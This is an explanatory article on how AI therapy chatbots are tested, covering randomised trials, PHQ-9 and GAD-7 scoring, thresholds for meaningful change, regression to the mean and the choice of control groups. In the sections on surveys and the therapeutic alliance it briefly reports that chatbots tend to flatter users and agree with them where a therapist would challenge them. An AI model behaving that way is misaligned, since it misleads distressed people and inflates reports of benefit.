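# Clinical validation of AI psychotherapy chatbots: randomised trials, symptom scores and the therapeutic alliance

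## Therapy chatbots and how a treatment is tested

A therapy chatbot is a computer program that converses with someone, by text or voice, to relieve depression, anxiety or distress. The idea dates to the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that picked a keyword from the user's sentence and used it to form a question. If a user typed that they had issues with their mother, the program replied with a request to say more about her. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that users found ELIZA comforting and empathetic even though it understood nothing they typed, which surprised Weizenbaum.

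Today's programs are far more capable, and researchers test them much as they would test a drug or a course of psychotherapy. They ask whether symptoms fall because of the chatbot or would have fallen anyway, and whether the relationship that users report with the program means what it would mean with a human therapist. Clinicians call that relationship the therapeutic alliance, a collaboration between patient and therapist that consists of agreed goals, agreed tasks and a personal bond.

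### What happens in an exchange

Many of the chatbots in trials deliver a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on habitual negative thoughts and the behaviour that goes with them. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviews fourteen studies of such programs. Two techniques recur in these studies. In cognitive restructuring, the patient examines a distressing thought and looks for a fairer one. In behavioural activation, the patient plans and carries out activities likely to lift their mood.

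An invented example shows how a chatbot does this in a few minutes. A student types that a friend has ignored her message for two days and must be sick of her. The program asks how bad she feels from 0 to 10, and she answers 8. It then asks for evidence for and against the thought. She remembers two facts against it: the friend has an exam this week and was also slow to reply last term. When the program asks her to rewrite the thought, she types that the friend is probably busy and that she could just ask. Her rating drops to 5. The program then suggests a walk she had said she enjoyed, and starts the next day's conversation by asking whether she went.

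A printed worksheet could include most of these questions, and in at least two of the trials that Im and Woo review, the comparison group received an e-book.

### Scripted and generative replies

A scripted chatbot would run the student's exercise using replies that its designers wrote in advance and arranged in a decision tree. The program picks a branch using a button press, a keyword or a classifier, which is a model trained to sort sentences into categories. The classifier might put the student's first message in a category such as "trouble with a friend", and every user whose message is put there reads the same sympathetic sentence. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, call these programs rule-based and define them partly by their inability to generate content. Clinicians can check the whole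 script before anyone uses it, but a long or tangled message may fit none of the categories.

A generative chatbot writes its replies with a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. As *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* explains, the model splits the conversation so far into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and calculates which earlier tokens matter most for predicting the next one. It adds that token and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply to the student could therefore mention the exam, and the same message sent twice could get two different replies. Developers steer the model with written instructions, extra training data and safeguards, but nobody can read every reply beforehand, and some may be false or unsuitable.

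Some products combine the two methods. Im and Woo class Wysa and Youper, two commercial apps, as hybrids that put rule-based safeguards around machine-learning components. The market has moved towards generative systems. The app for Woebot, a scripted chatbot from 2017, closed in 2025, and Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, attribute this to regulatory uncertainty and a broader preference for generative systems. Three of Im and Woo's fourteen studies tested versions of Woebot, so some of the evidence concerns a discontinued app.

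### Products built for therapy and products used for it

Many people who talk to software about their troubles use products that weren't built for that purpose. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) separates general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from wellness apps, whose makers design them for stress or emotional well-being but make no medical claims. It groups Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities, with ChatGPT, but it helps to separate those two as well when judging evidence. In a companion app like Character.AI, the relationship itself is the product, whereas a general assistant is mostly a tool for searching, writing and work, though people also confide in it.

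The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health medical devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Because the definition depends on a product's intended purpose, a wellness app that promises only to ease stress can fall outside it even if people use the app for help with depression.

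All these labels depend on what the maker intends or claims, and users seem to take little notice of them. Golden and Aboujaoude mention a Character.AI personality named "Licensed CBT Therapist" that has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats. Yet the evidence differs by label. The American Psychological Association notes that the studies suggesting a benefit tested purpose-built tools, and that research on general-purpose chatbots used methods too weak to support strong conclusions. A good result for a purpose-built chatbot is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT, even if both run on similar models, because the instructions, safeguards and users all differ.

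### How many people use them

Surveys disagree widely on how common it is to use chatbots for emotional support. In February 2026, one in ten US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Emotional support ranked eighth of nine purposes, and searching for information ranked higher at 42%. A few months earlier, the American Psychological Association had called emotional support one of the most common uses. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts use at 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over.

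In a nationally representative survey from November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (RAND, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026). That is about 8.2 million people, nearly as many as the 19.8% who had received counselling from a professional. Of those who used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody.

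Most of the higher figures come from surveys that asked a broader question or counted only people who already use AI. In the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of 2,028 participants reported use in the past year, but the question also covered companionship and social interaction, and only 8% reported weekly use. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had used it for mental health support, as had almost half of the users in severe distress. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of regular users sought personal and emotional support, a category that included help with decisions.

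At the low end, Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports a share of nearly 3% among adolescents in England, less than a sixth of the RAND figure. Differences in country, age range and question wording may all contribute to the gap, but it is hard to say how much each does. For adults, Pew's 10% is probably the safest figure, since the survey covered both users and non-users and its question was plain.

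### The steps of a randomised trial

In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had sought such advice called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. In addition, people look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did. To find out what the chatbot contributed, researchers need to know how similar people fare without it, which they usually learn from a randomised controlled trial (RCT).

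Researchers first decide who is eligible. The trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, admitted 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Eligibility rules also limit whom the results apply to. Du and colleagues excluded people at risk of suicide from their review of trials, so its averages provide little evidence about them.

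Everyone who enters then fills in questionnaires, commonly the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, which give their baseline scores. Next, a computer randomly assigns each person to the chatbot or a comparison group. Random assignment tends to even out differences between the groups, both those researchers have measured, such as age and symptom severity, and those they have not thought of, such as a supportive flatmate or a coming divorce. But it does so only on average, and in a group of fifteen, two or three unusual people can still skew the result.

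During the treatment period, one group uses the chatbot while the other waits for it or receives something else. This period lasted one to eight weeks in the studies that Im and Woo review. Both groups answer the questionnaires again at the end, and better trials repeat them at a later follow-up to test whether any gain lasts. The Therabot researchers measured symptoms at four and eight weeks. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 31 reviews, found few randomised trials of chatbots and limited data beyond twelve weeks.

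In Im and Woo's studies, dropout ranged from almost nobody among students who used Tess, a text-message chatbot, to about half of participants in an eight-week study of Woebot for substance use. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they used the treatment.

Suppose 100 people get a chatbot. Sixty keep using it and improve by 6 points on average, while forty give up and improve by 1. The comparison group improves by 3. If researchers analyse only the people who kept using the chatbot, its advantage is 3 points. An intention-to-treat analysis includes all 100 people, whose average improvement is 4 points, so the advantage is 1. The smaller figure is fairer because people who are recovering anyway may find it easier to persist, and the comparison group still includes everyone who would have given up. Du and colleagues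 preferred intention-to-treat results wherever a trial reported them. A weakness of the method is that people who abandon an app often abandon the questionnaires too, so researchers have to estimate their missing scores.

### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

Trials use different questionnaires with different ranges, so researchers convert their results to a common scale. The standardised effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the chatbot group finishes with an average PHQ-9 score of 10, the comparison group finishes with 12, and the standard deviation is 5, then *d* = (12 − 10) / 5 = 0.4. Many papers report Hedges' *g*, the same ratio with a slight correction for small samples. By a convention from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 counts as small,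 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect size depend on how much patients' scores vary. If the researchers recruit only people with similar scores, the standard deviation might be 4, and the same two-point difference becomes 0.5. In a more mixed group with a standard deviation of 6, it becomes 0.33, although the patients have gained just as much.

A single trial gives only an estimate, since different participants would have produced a somewhat different number. The 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For two groups of equal size *n*, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(2/*n*) on either side of *d*. With 100 people in each group, the example's 0.4 has an interval from 0.12 to 0.68, which excludes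 zero. With 14 in each group, the interval runs from −0.34 to 1.14, a range that includes both a modest harm and a large benefit. Im and Woo's smallest trial, of a Swedish chatbot called Shim, had 28 participants in total.

Du and colleagues combined results for depression and calculated *g* = 0.27 for scripted chatbots, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. Their estimate for generative chatbots was higher, at 0.41, but it is less informative because its interval is much wider, from −0.73 to 1.55.

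### The relation users report

Random assignment is less useful for studying the therapeutic alliance than for studying symptoms. Researchers measure the alliance by questionnaire, usually the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), and people on a waiting list have no therapist to rate, so the trial has no control score to compare with the chatbot's. For Therabot, researchers instead used scores that outpatients had given to human therapists, and found the chatbot's score comparable. Comparing them this way assumes that people mean the same thing when they answer these questions about a program as when they answer them about a human therapist.

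The American Psychological Association doubts that users form a real therapeutic alliance with chatbots, and warns of a "false sense of therapeutic alliance". It argues that the relationship is one-sided whatever the user feels, and that many chatbots agree with their users where a trained therapist would sometimes challenge them. Im and Woo accept that the bond may be shallower than one with a human, but think it can be enough to keep people satisfied and using the program. Both could be right, since a one-sided attachment might still bring someone back to their exercises. It is harder to show that the attachment also helps them recover, as the alliance with a human therapist appears to do.

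## PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores and how much change matters

Most of these studies measure recovery by a lower score on a short questionnaire. Nyakhar and Wang (2025), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being*, reviewed nine studies of chatbots for students and counted fourteen outcome measures. Five studies used the GAD-7 for anxiety and four used the PHQ-9 for depression. Both take a few minutes and need no clinician, which suits online trials.

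### What the questionnaires ask

The PHQ-9 has one item for each of the nine symptoms of depression in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual: loss of interest or pleasure, low mood, disturbed sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, a sense of failure, poor concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Patients rate how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") through 1 ("several days") and 2 ("more than half the days") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because those numbers would be easy for clinicians to remember.

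In a validation study of the PHQ-9, 6,000 patients in fifteen clinics filled in the questionnaire. A mental health professional who had not seen their answers interviewed 580 of them by telephone within 48 hours. Of those diagnosed with major depression in the interview, 88% had scored 10 or more (the sensitivity of that cutoff), and 88% of those without it had scored below 10 (the specificity). Answers to the nine items also tended to rise and fall together, with an internal consistency of 0.86 to 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. Clinic scores correlated at 0.84 with scores from the telephone interview, a measure of the questionnaire's test-retest reliability.

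In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2006), Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues built the GAD-7 from the seven of thirteen candidate questions that correlated best with the total score. These cover nervousness, uncontrollable worry, worry about different things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and a fear that something awful might happen. Each answer scores 0 to 3, as on the PHQ-9, so the maximum is 21, and scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark mild, moderate and severe anxiety. In 965 interviewed patients, a cutoff of 10 had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82%. Internal consistency was 0.92 and test-retest reliability was 0.83.

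GAD-7 scores correlated at 0.75 with scores on an eight-item version of the depression questionnaire. People who become less depressed usually report less anxiety as well, so if a chatbot group improves on both scales, that is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

### Why a high score is not a diagnosis

Most patients with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more did not have major depression, even though this cutoff had a sensitivity and specificity of 88%. Interviewers telephoned 580 patients, of whom 103 had scored 10 or more. Of those 103, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Only 7% of patients in these clinics had major depression, so even a small error rate among the rest produced many false positives. If 40% had major depression, the same sensitivity and specificity would make a high score correct about 83% of the time.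 For the GAD-7, Spitzer and colleagues found that 29% of patients who reached the cutoff had generalised anxiety disorder.

The total also doesn't show which symptoms produced it. Someone who has had low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, poor appetite and poor concentration on more than half the days scores 10 and meets the symptom count for major depression, which requires five symptoms at that frequency, including low mood or loss of interest. The parent of a newborn might also score 10, with poor sleep, tiredness and poor appetite nearly every day and some trouble concentrating, but have neither low mood nor loss of interest. Even when the symptoms fit, Kroenke and colleagues expect a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before diagnosing depression. A trial that recruits by questionnaire alone therefore studies people with raised scores, some of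 whom have no disorder.

### The minimal important difference

The minimal important difference is the smallest change in a score that patients or clinicians would consider important. Researchers commonly put it at 5 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7, so a fall from 14 to 11 on the PHQ-9 would not reach it. *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a study of an online peer support service, uses both figures.

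The 5-point threshold for the PHQ-9 began as a rule of thumb. In *The PHQ-9* (2002), Kroenke and Spitzer noted that each 5-point step was associated with a moderate difference in patients' quality of life and daily functioning. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* (2004) also arrived at 5 points. Its researchers gave the questionnaire twice, seven days apart, to subgroups of older adults in a depression trial, and doubled the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the random error in one score. Neither calculation used the patients' own judgement of whether they felt better. The 4-point threshold for the GAD-7 comes from *Sensitivity to change and minimal clinically important difference* (2020), which analysed 261 patients in a trial for chronic depression and recommended confirming the result in trials of anxiety treatment.

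Patients who are asked directly tend to notice smaller changes. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) followed 400 patients in UK primary care and asked them every two weeks whether they felt better, the same or worse. Patients with moderate symptoms were more likely to answer "better" than "the same" once their score had fallen by 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 or 1.5 on the GAD-7. As a rough guide, Kounali and colleagues suggest a fall of a fifth from the starting score.

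Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, used data from 1,122 patients in two depression trials to estimate the drop in score at which a patient is as likely as not to report feeling better. The drop averaged 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it ranged from zero in people with minimal symptoms to 14 points in those with the highest PHQ-9 scores.

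*The Effectiveness of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation in Adolescents and Young Adults* uses a higher threshold of 6 PHQ-9 points, which other researchers had derived from clinicians' severity ratings in two trials of esketamine, a drug for treatment-resistant depression.

Part of this spread probably reflects how ill the patients were, and some of it may come from the statistics. Terluin, Roos and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing baseline dependency of anchor-based minimal important change (MIC)*, warn against sorting patients by baseline score to see whether the threshold depends on severity. A baseline score contains random error, and the same error enters the change score, so sorting this way can make the threshold appear to depend on severity when it doesn't. Kounali and colleagues avoided this by sorting patients with a separate assessment. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues modelled the baseline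 scores, so the steep rise they found, from 0 to 14 points, may be partly an artefact. For people with moderate symptoms, 2 to 4 points on the PHQ-9 seems a fair estimate of the smallest change they would notice, which makes 5 a cautious standard.

All these figures describe change in one person, so they are poorly suited to judging the difference between two groups' averages. *Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy versus treatment as usual after non-remission*, a UK trial, recruited enough people to detect a difference of 2.59 PHQ-9 points between its groups, although it gives 6 points as a reliable improvement for an individual. These are compatible because an average advantage of 2.59 could mean that a third of patients benefited by nearly 8 points and the rest not at all. Requiring a chatbot to beat the comparison group by 5 points is therefore too strict. Still, with that trial's standard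 deviation of 5.4, the standardised effect of 0.27 that Du and colleagues calculated for scripted chatbots would be about 1.5 points, which is small by either standard.

### Response, remission and reliable change

Response usually means that a patient's score has at least halved, and remission means that it has fallen below 5. These definitions have changed over time. Kroenke and colleagues first suggested counting a patient as improved if the score halved and ended below 10. A year later, Kroenke and Spitzer called any score below 10 a partial response.

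Researchers can describe the same patients as mostly better or mostly still ill, depending on which standard they use. In *Psychiatric hospitalization as a site of stigma reduction*, a study from a hospital unit for mood disorders, the average PHQ-9 score of 35 patients fell from 16.8 to 8.9. Of these, 69% improved by at least 5 points, 54% halved their score and 23% reached remission.

Reliable change is a test of whether one person's score has moved further than the questionnaire's random error would explain. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out the method, and Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, goes through it step by step. It starts with the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, that is 5 × √0.16, or 2 points.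 A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the next step multiplies by √2 and gives 2.83. If nothing had really changed, 95% of differences would lie within 1.96 times that amount:

reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability) = 1.96 × 1.414 × 5 × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 points

PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so in practice the threshold is a fall of 6 points. National Health Service (NHS) talking therapy services in England use that figure, and 4 points for the GAD-7, according to *Understanding the psychological therapy treatment outcomes for young adults*.

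The smallest GAD-7 change that measurement error is unlikely to explain depends on which reliability figure is used in Jacobson and Truax's formula. Spitzer and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.7 among patients with generalised anxiety disorder. With that and the GAD-7's test-retest reliability of 0.83, the formula gives 5.4 points, so an improvement of 4 points, the NHS threshold, could be measurement error. With the internal consistency of 0.92 instead, the formula gives 3.7 points, which fits the NHS threshold well. Jacobson and Truax use test-retest reliability in their worked example.

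The threshold for reliable change also depends on the sample. *A Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Internet-Delivered Intervention for Depressive Symptoms* used its own participants' scores to calculate a PHQ-9 threshold of 3.97 points, so a 4-point fall counted as reliable in that trial but would not in an NHS clinic. Among participants who answered the follow-up, 76% of those who received the online therapy improved reliably, as did 32% of those on the waiting list. The formula excludes only measurement error, so an improvement caused by a new job or the end of a bad winter can still count as reliable.

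### Cutoffs, percentages and group differences

Jacobson and Truax wanted patients to show reliable change and to finish within the healthy range. *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* describes a similar double test used by the NHS. To count as "reliably recovered", a patient who began above the cutoff for depression or anxiety must improve reliably and finish below both cutoffs, which are 10 on the PHQ-9 and 8 on the GAD-7.

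Crossing a cutoff isn't enough to show meaningful improvement. Suppose ten people start using a chatbot with PHQ-9 scores of 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 13, 14, 16, 18 and 19, an average of 13. A month later, the five who started at 10 each score 9, and nobody else has changed. The average has fallen only to 12.5, but the company could truthfully say that 50% of users no longer screen positive for depression, because they have dropped below the cutoff of 10. None of them has changed reliably, and few would notice a one-point difference. The cutoff can also hide a large improvement, since someone who goes from 24 to 12 has halved a severe score but still counts as a case.

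Percentage reductions can also mislead, because they describe one group and leave out what would have happened anyway. Suppose a chatbot group's average falls from 15 to 10, a reduction of 33%. If the comparison group's average falls from 15 to 14 over the same period, the chatbot's advantage is 4 points. If the comparison group's average falls to 10.5 instead, the advantage is half a point.

Nyakhar and Wang's review reports that users of XiaoNan, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, improved by 5.25 points on the PHQ-9, or about 40%. The control group improved by 2.98 points, a difference of 2.27 points. One of the review's tables describes the control group's change as minimal, although it was more than half as large as the chatbot group's.

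Effect sizes compare the groups, but they depend on the spread of scores, so a large effect size can describe a trivial gain. Jacobson and Truax give the example of an obesity treatment that takes off only two pounds.

### Regression to the mean

Many mental health studies admit only people whose scores are high when they join. *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness* (Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-week study of a chatbot called Wayhaven. The study admitted only students who scored at least 3 out of 6 on a two-item test for either depression or anxiety. Both kinds of symptoms fell significantly over the week, but the study had no comparison group.

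Some of that fall would probably have happened without Wayhaven. A high score reflects a person's usual state, but it also reflects a bad week and some chance in how they answered, and bad weeks tend to pass. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the average in the wider population stays constant, a simple formula gives the expected fall:

expected fall = (1 − *r*) × (recruits' average − population average)

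Here *r* is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions. Suppose students in general average 7 on the PHQ-9 and the recruits average 15. With a correlation of 0.84, the recruits' average should fall by 1.3 points without treatment. But that correlation comes from questionnaires two days apart, and people's moods change more over a month. If the correlation were 0.6, the expected fall would be 3.2 points, nearly twice what Kounali and colleagues' moderately ill patients needed to feel better.

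In one of Bauer-Staeb and colleagues' two trials, patients who said they felt about the same had still improved by 0.95 PHQ-9 points at the first follow-up, then by 0.42 and 0.22 at the next two. In the other trial, whose patients were more severely depressed, the first two improvements were 2.19 and 0.61 points. Regression to the mean would produce this early drop in scores, though many of these patients were also receiving treatment, and people may answer a questionnaire differently once they know it. A randomised comparison group should regress by about the same amount, so researchers can subtract its change from the treatment group's.

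### Short trials and mild symptoms

A two-week recall period can understate improvement in a two-week trial. For example, a student who has slept badly every night might start using a chatbot and sleep well from the eighth day on. At the end of the trial, she would have had seven bad nights out of fourteen and would correctly answer "several days". Her score on that item would fall only from 3 to 1, even though the problem had gone. In a one-week trial, half the recall period would come before treatment began. Spitzer and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and suggested that treatment trials might ask about a shorter period, such as the past week.

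Reyes-Portillo and colleagues adjusted the questionnaires' recall periods in the Wayhaven study so that they would not overlap. But they also gave the questionnaires right after the first conversation, which could be as short as five minutes, and it is hard to see what the answer "nearly every day" could mean over so short a time. The paper's figures also need some caution, since it reports baseline GAD-7 scores ranging from 3 to 23, and the scale's maximum is 21.

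Samples with mild symptoms create a floor effect, because someone who starts at 4 cannot improve by 5. Among Kounali and colleagues' patients with mild symptoms who said they felt better, only 35% had a PHQ-9 fall larger than the threshold, compared with 60% or more of those with worse symptoms. They conclude that if a treatment worked equally well for everyone, people with low scores would be unlikely to notice a benefit. A chatbot for mildly stressed students may therefore look weak because the scale cannot show much improvement. In samples with high scores, regression to the mean makes a chatbot look more effective than it is unless researchers subtract it. It therefore helps to check users' starting scores before comparing two chatbots' results.

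### Who does the rating

Participants in a chatbot trial usually know whether they got the chatbot, and they rate their own symptoms. Someone who has spent a month on a program, or who likes it, may mark "several days" where she would otherwise mark "more than half the days". Doing this on three items lowers her score by 3 points. Kroenke and Spitzer recognised a related bias in a trial of depression care for older adults, in which the nurses who treated the patients also asked them the PHQ-9 questions.

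Alternatively, a clinician who doesn't know which group a patient is in can rate the patient's symptoms. Kroenke and colleagues describe the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression as the standard outcome measure in clinical trials, but it takes 15 to 30 minutes of a trained clinician's time. The Montgomery-Åsberg scale is about half as long and also requires training. Trained raters are a considerable expense for a small team testing an app on students. Nyakhar and Wang list reliance on self-report among the weaknesses of the studies they reviewed.

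Makers of digital treatments can set a less biased threshold for meaningful improvement by checking symptom scores against clinicians' ratings. *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* analyses Montgomery-Åsberg scores from a trial of Rejoyn, a digital treatment for major depression that patients use alongside other care. The researchers compared those scores with clinicians' overall ratings of severity and recommended counting an improvement of 8 points as meaningful. Clinicians still depend heavily on what patients tell them, so some bias remains.

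### Item 9 and the duty to respond

The last item of the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. In a clinic, a doctor can read the answer and ask more about it. In a remote trial, a participant who chooses "nearly every day" may reasonably assume that somebody has read the answer, but it might go unread until someone analyses the results weeks later.

Researchers who include the item therefore need a safety procedure before the first person joins. They have to decide which answers will trigger a response, who will contact the participant and how quickly, and what happens if the participant can't be reached. They also need each participant's phone number and location, and the questionnaire should show crisis contacts as soon as someone gives a worrying answer. Someone has to ask further about these answers, although most will turn out not to mean immediate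 danger. Kroenke and Spitzer report that few of the primary care patients who endorse the item, even among those depressed enough to need antidepressants, prove to have true suicidal thoughts when a clinician asks further.

Some researchers leave out the ninth item and use the remaining eight, known as the PHQ-8. Kroenke and Spitzer accept this when nobody can follow up the answers, as in internet surveys. Leaving the item out has little effect on accuracy, since it typically adds only a point or two to the total. Reyes-Portillo and colleagues used the PHQ-8, and every screen in Wayhaven had a button that connected students to crisis lines.

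That button helps only participants who press it. A depressed participant may be suicidal whether or not the questionnaire includes a question about it, and without that question researchers lose a routine way to notice that some users are getting worse. Kroenke and Spitzer recommend keeping all nine questions for most studies of clinical populations.

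## What the choice of comparison group does to a result

Subtracting the comparison group's improvement from the chatbot group's leaves the effect of whatever only the chatbot group had. Suppose the PHQ-9 scores of a chatbot's users fall by 6 points in eight weeks, with 2.5 points coming from natural recovery and regression to the mean, 0.5 from answering questionnaires and so noticing one's moods, 0.5 from general information about depression, 1.5 from hope and from time spent on something that feels like treatment, and 1 from the therapeutic conversation. Real improvement doesn't divide this neatly, but these invented figures show how much one chatbot's result can vary depending on the comparison group.

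| Comparison group | Causes it removes | Causes it leaves in | Chatbot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All | 6 points |
| Waiting list | Natural recovery, regression to the mean, questionnaires | Information, hope, attention, conversation, any setback from waiting | 3 points, or more if waiting slows recovery |
| Assessment only | Natural recovery, regression to the mean, questionnaires | Information, hope, attention, conversation | 3 points |
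| Reading material | The same, plus information | Most of the hope and attention, conversation | About 2.5 points |
| Credible but inert app | Natural recovery, regression to the mean, questionnaires, hope, attention | Information, conversation | 1.5 points |
| Another chatbot | Whatever the two programs share | Differences between the programs | Perhaps 0.5 points |
| Human therapy | Whatever program and therapist share | Differences between them | Perhaps none, or a deficit |

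In *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials*, Goldberg, Sun and colleagues (2023) sort the comparison groups in app trials into eleven types and grade them by strength, from Class V, which includes waiting lists, to Class I, which includes established therapies. They don't recommend the strongest comparison for every trial. Researchers running an early study may reasonably test only whether an app does better than the passage of time, because a stronger comparison usually yields a smaller difference and so needs more participants.

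### A fall with nothing to subtract

Spring Health, a US mental health company, tested an early generative chatbot on 125 adults in late 2025 (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*). Everyone got the chatbot for two weeks and was paid to use it. Among the 96 people who started with at least mild depressive symptoms, the average PHQ-8 score fell from 10.1 to 8.8 (Hedges' *g* = −0.32, interval −0.52 to −0.11). Anxiety fell by the same standardised amount.

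The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but every other cause in the table remains possible. Regression to the mean is a strong candidate because the company admitted only people with raised scores on a short screening test, then excluded anyone who scored below 5 at baseline from the depression analysis. If similar adults average 6 points, and scores two weeks apart correlate at 0.7, the expected fall without any treatment is 0.3 × (10.1 − 6), or about 1.2 points. The observed fall was 1.3 points. The average and the correlation are both guesses, but plausible ones.

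People who started with worse symptoms improved more. The predicted effect was −0.29 for someone with a starting score of 10 and −0.84 for someone with a starting score of 15, and Graupensperger and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could meaningfully benefit more severely affected users. Regression to the mean produces the same pattern, because people furthest above their usual level tend to drop the most. Heavier users did not improve significantly more than lighter ones, although the payments kept most people's use within a narrow range.

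Graupensperger and colleagues acknowledge regression to the mean, but argue that the improvement looks larger than the short-term changes usually seen in waiting-list groups. However, a large review of psychotherapy trials, *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024), found that people on waiting lists improved by 0.37 on average. Many of them probably waited longer than two weeks, so the comparison is rough, but people can improve by 0.32 without a chatbot.

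### Waiting lists

Cuijpers and colleagues combined 333 trials of psychotherapy for adult depression, all of which included some human support. Therapy had an effect size of 0.95 against waiting lists and 0.63 against usual care. Patients who received therapy improved about as much in both kinds of trial (1.52 and 1.44), so the difference came mostly from the comparison groups, which improved by 0.37 on waiting lists and 0.64 in usual care.

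People on a waiting list may do worse than people in usual care because they put off making changes until treatment starts. Someone who expects treatment in eight weeks may delay seeing a doctor or taking up running again. The waiting list would then act as a nocebo, an inactive condition that makes people do worse because of what they expect. But usual care can include medication or therapy, which would produce the same difference even if waiting did no harm.

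A better test compares people on waiting lists with people who were neither given nor promised treatment. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014) combined 49 trials and found that the odds of responding were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list, though the difference did not hold after adjustment for publication bias. *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) estimated the ratio at 1.93 from 123 trials. Both analyses rely partly on indirect comparisons between separate trials, whose patients may have differed in other ways.

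Two experiments tested the effect of being told to wait for treatment. In one, *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013) sent 185 problem drinkers identical feedback on their drinking. They told half that the feedback was the treatment, and the other half that it was information to use until treatment came in four weeks. The groups did not differ on any of the three planned measures. Among people already taking steps to cut down, however, those told to wait had about six more drinks a week than those told they were receiving treatment.

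*Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (2024) tested the same idea online with 3,388 people, though only 954 supplied data a month later. Everyone again got the same help straight away, and the groups differed only in what they were told. Those told that their access was immediate drank 5% less than those told to wait, with an interval from 17% less to 8% more. The evidence that waiting lists enlarge effects is strong, but the evidence that waiting itself holds people back is only suggestive and, in these experiments, concerns alcohol. If the effect is real, it may be greatest in people who were about to act, and volunteers for a chatbot trial are likely to include many of them.

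Defenders of waiting-list comparisons usually reply that many patients do face a waiting list. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* notes that long waits are normal for non-urgent referrals in the NHS, so a waiting list can be a realistic comparison there. This is a good argument when a health service is deciding whether to offer a chatbot to people already on its waiting list, because any discouragement from waiting is then part of the situation the chatbot would improve.

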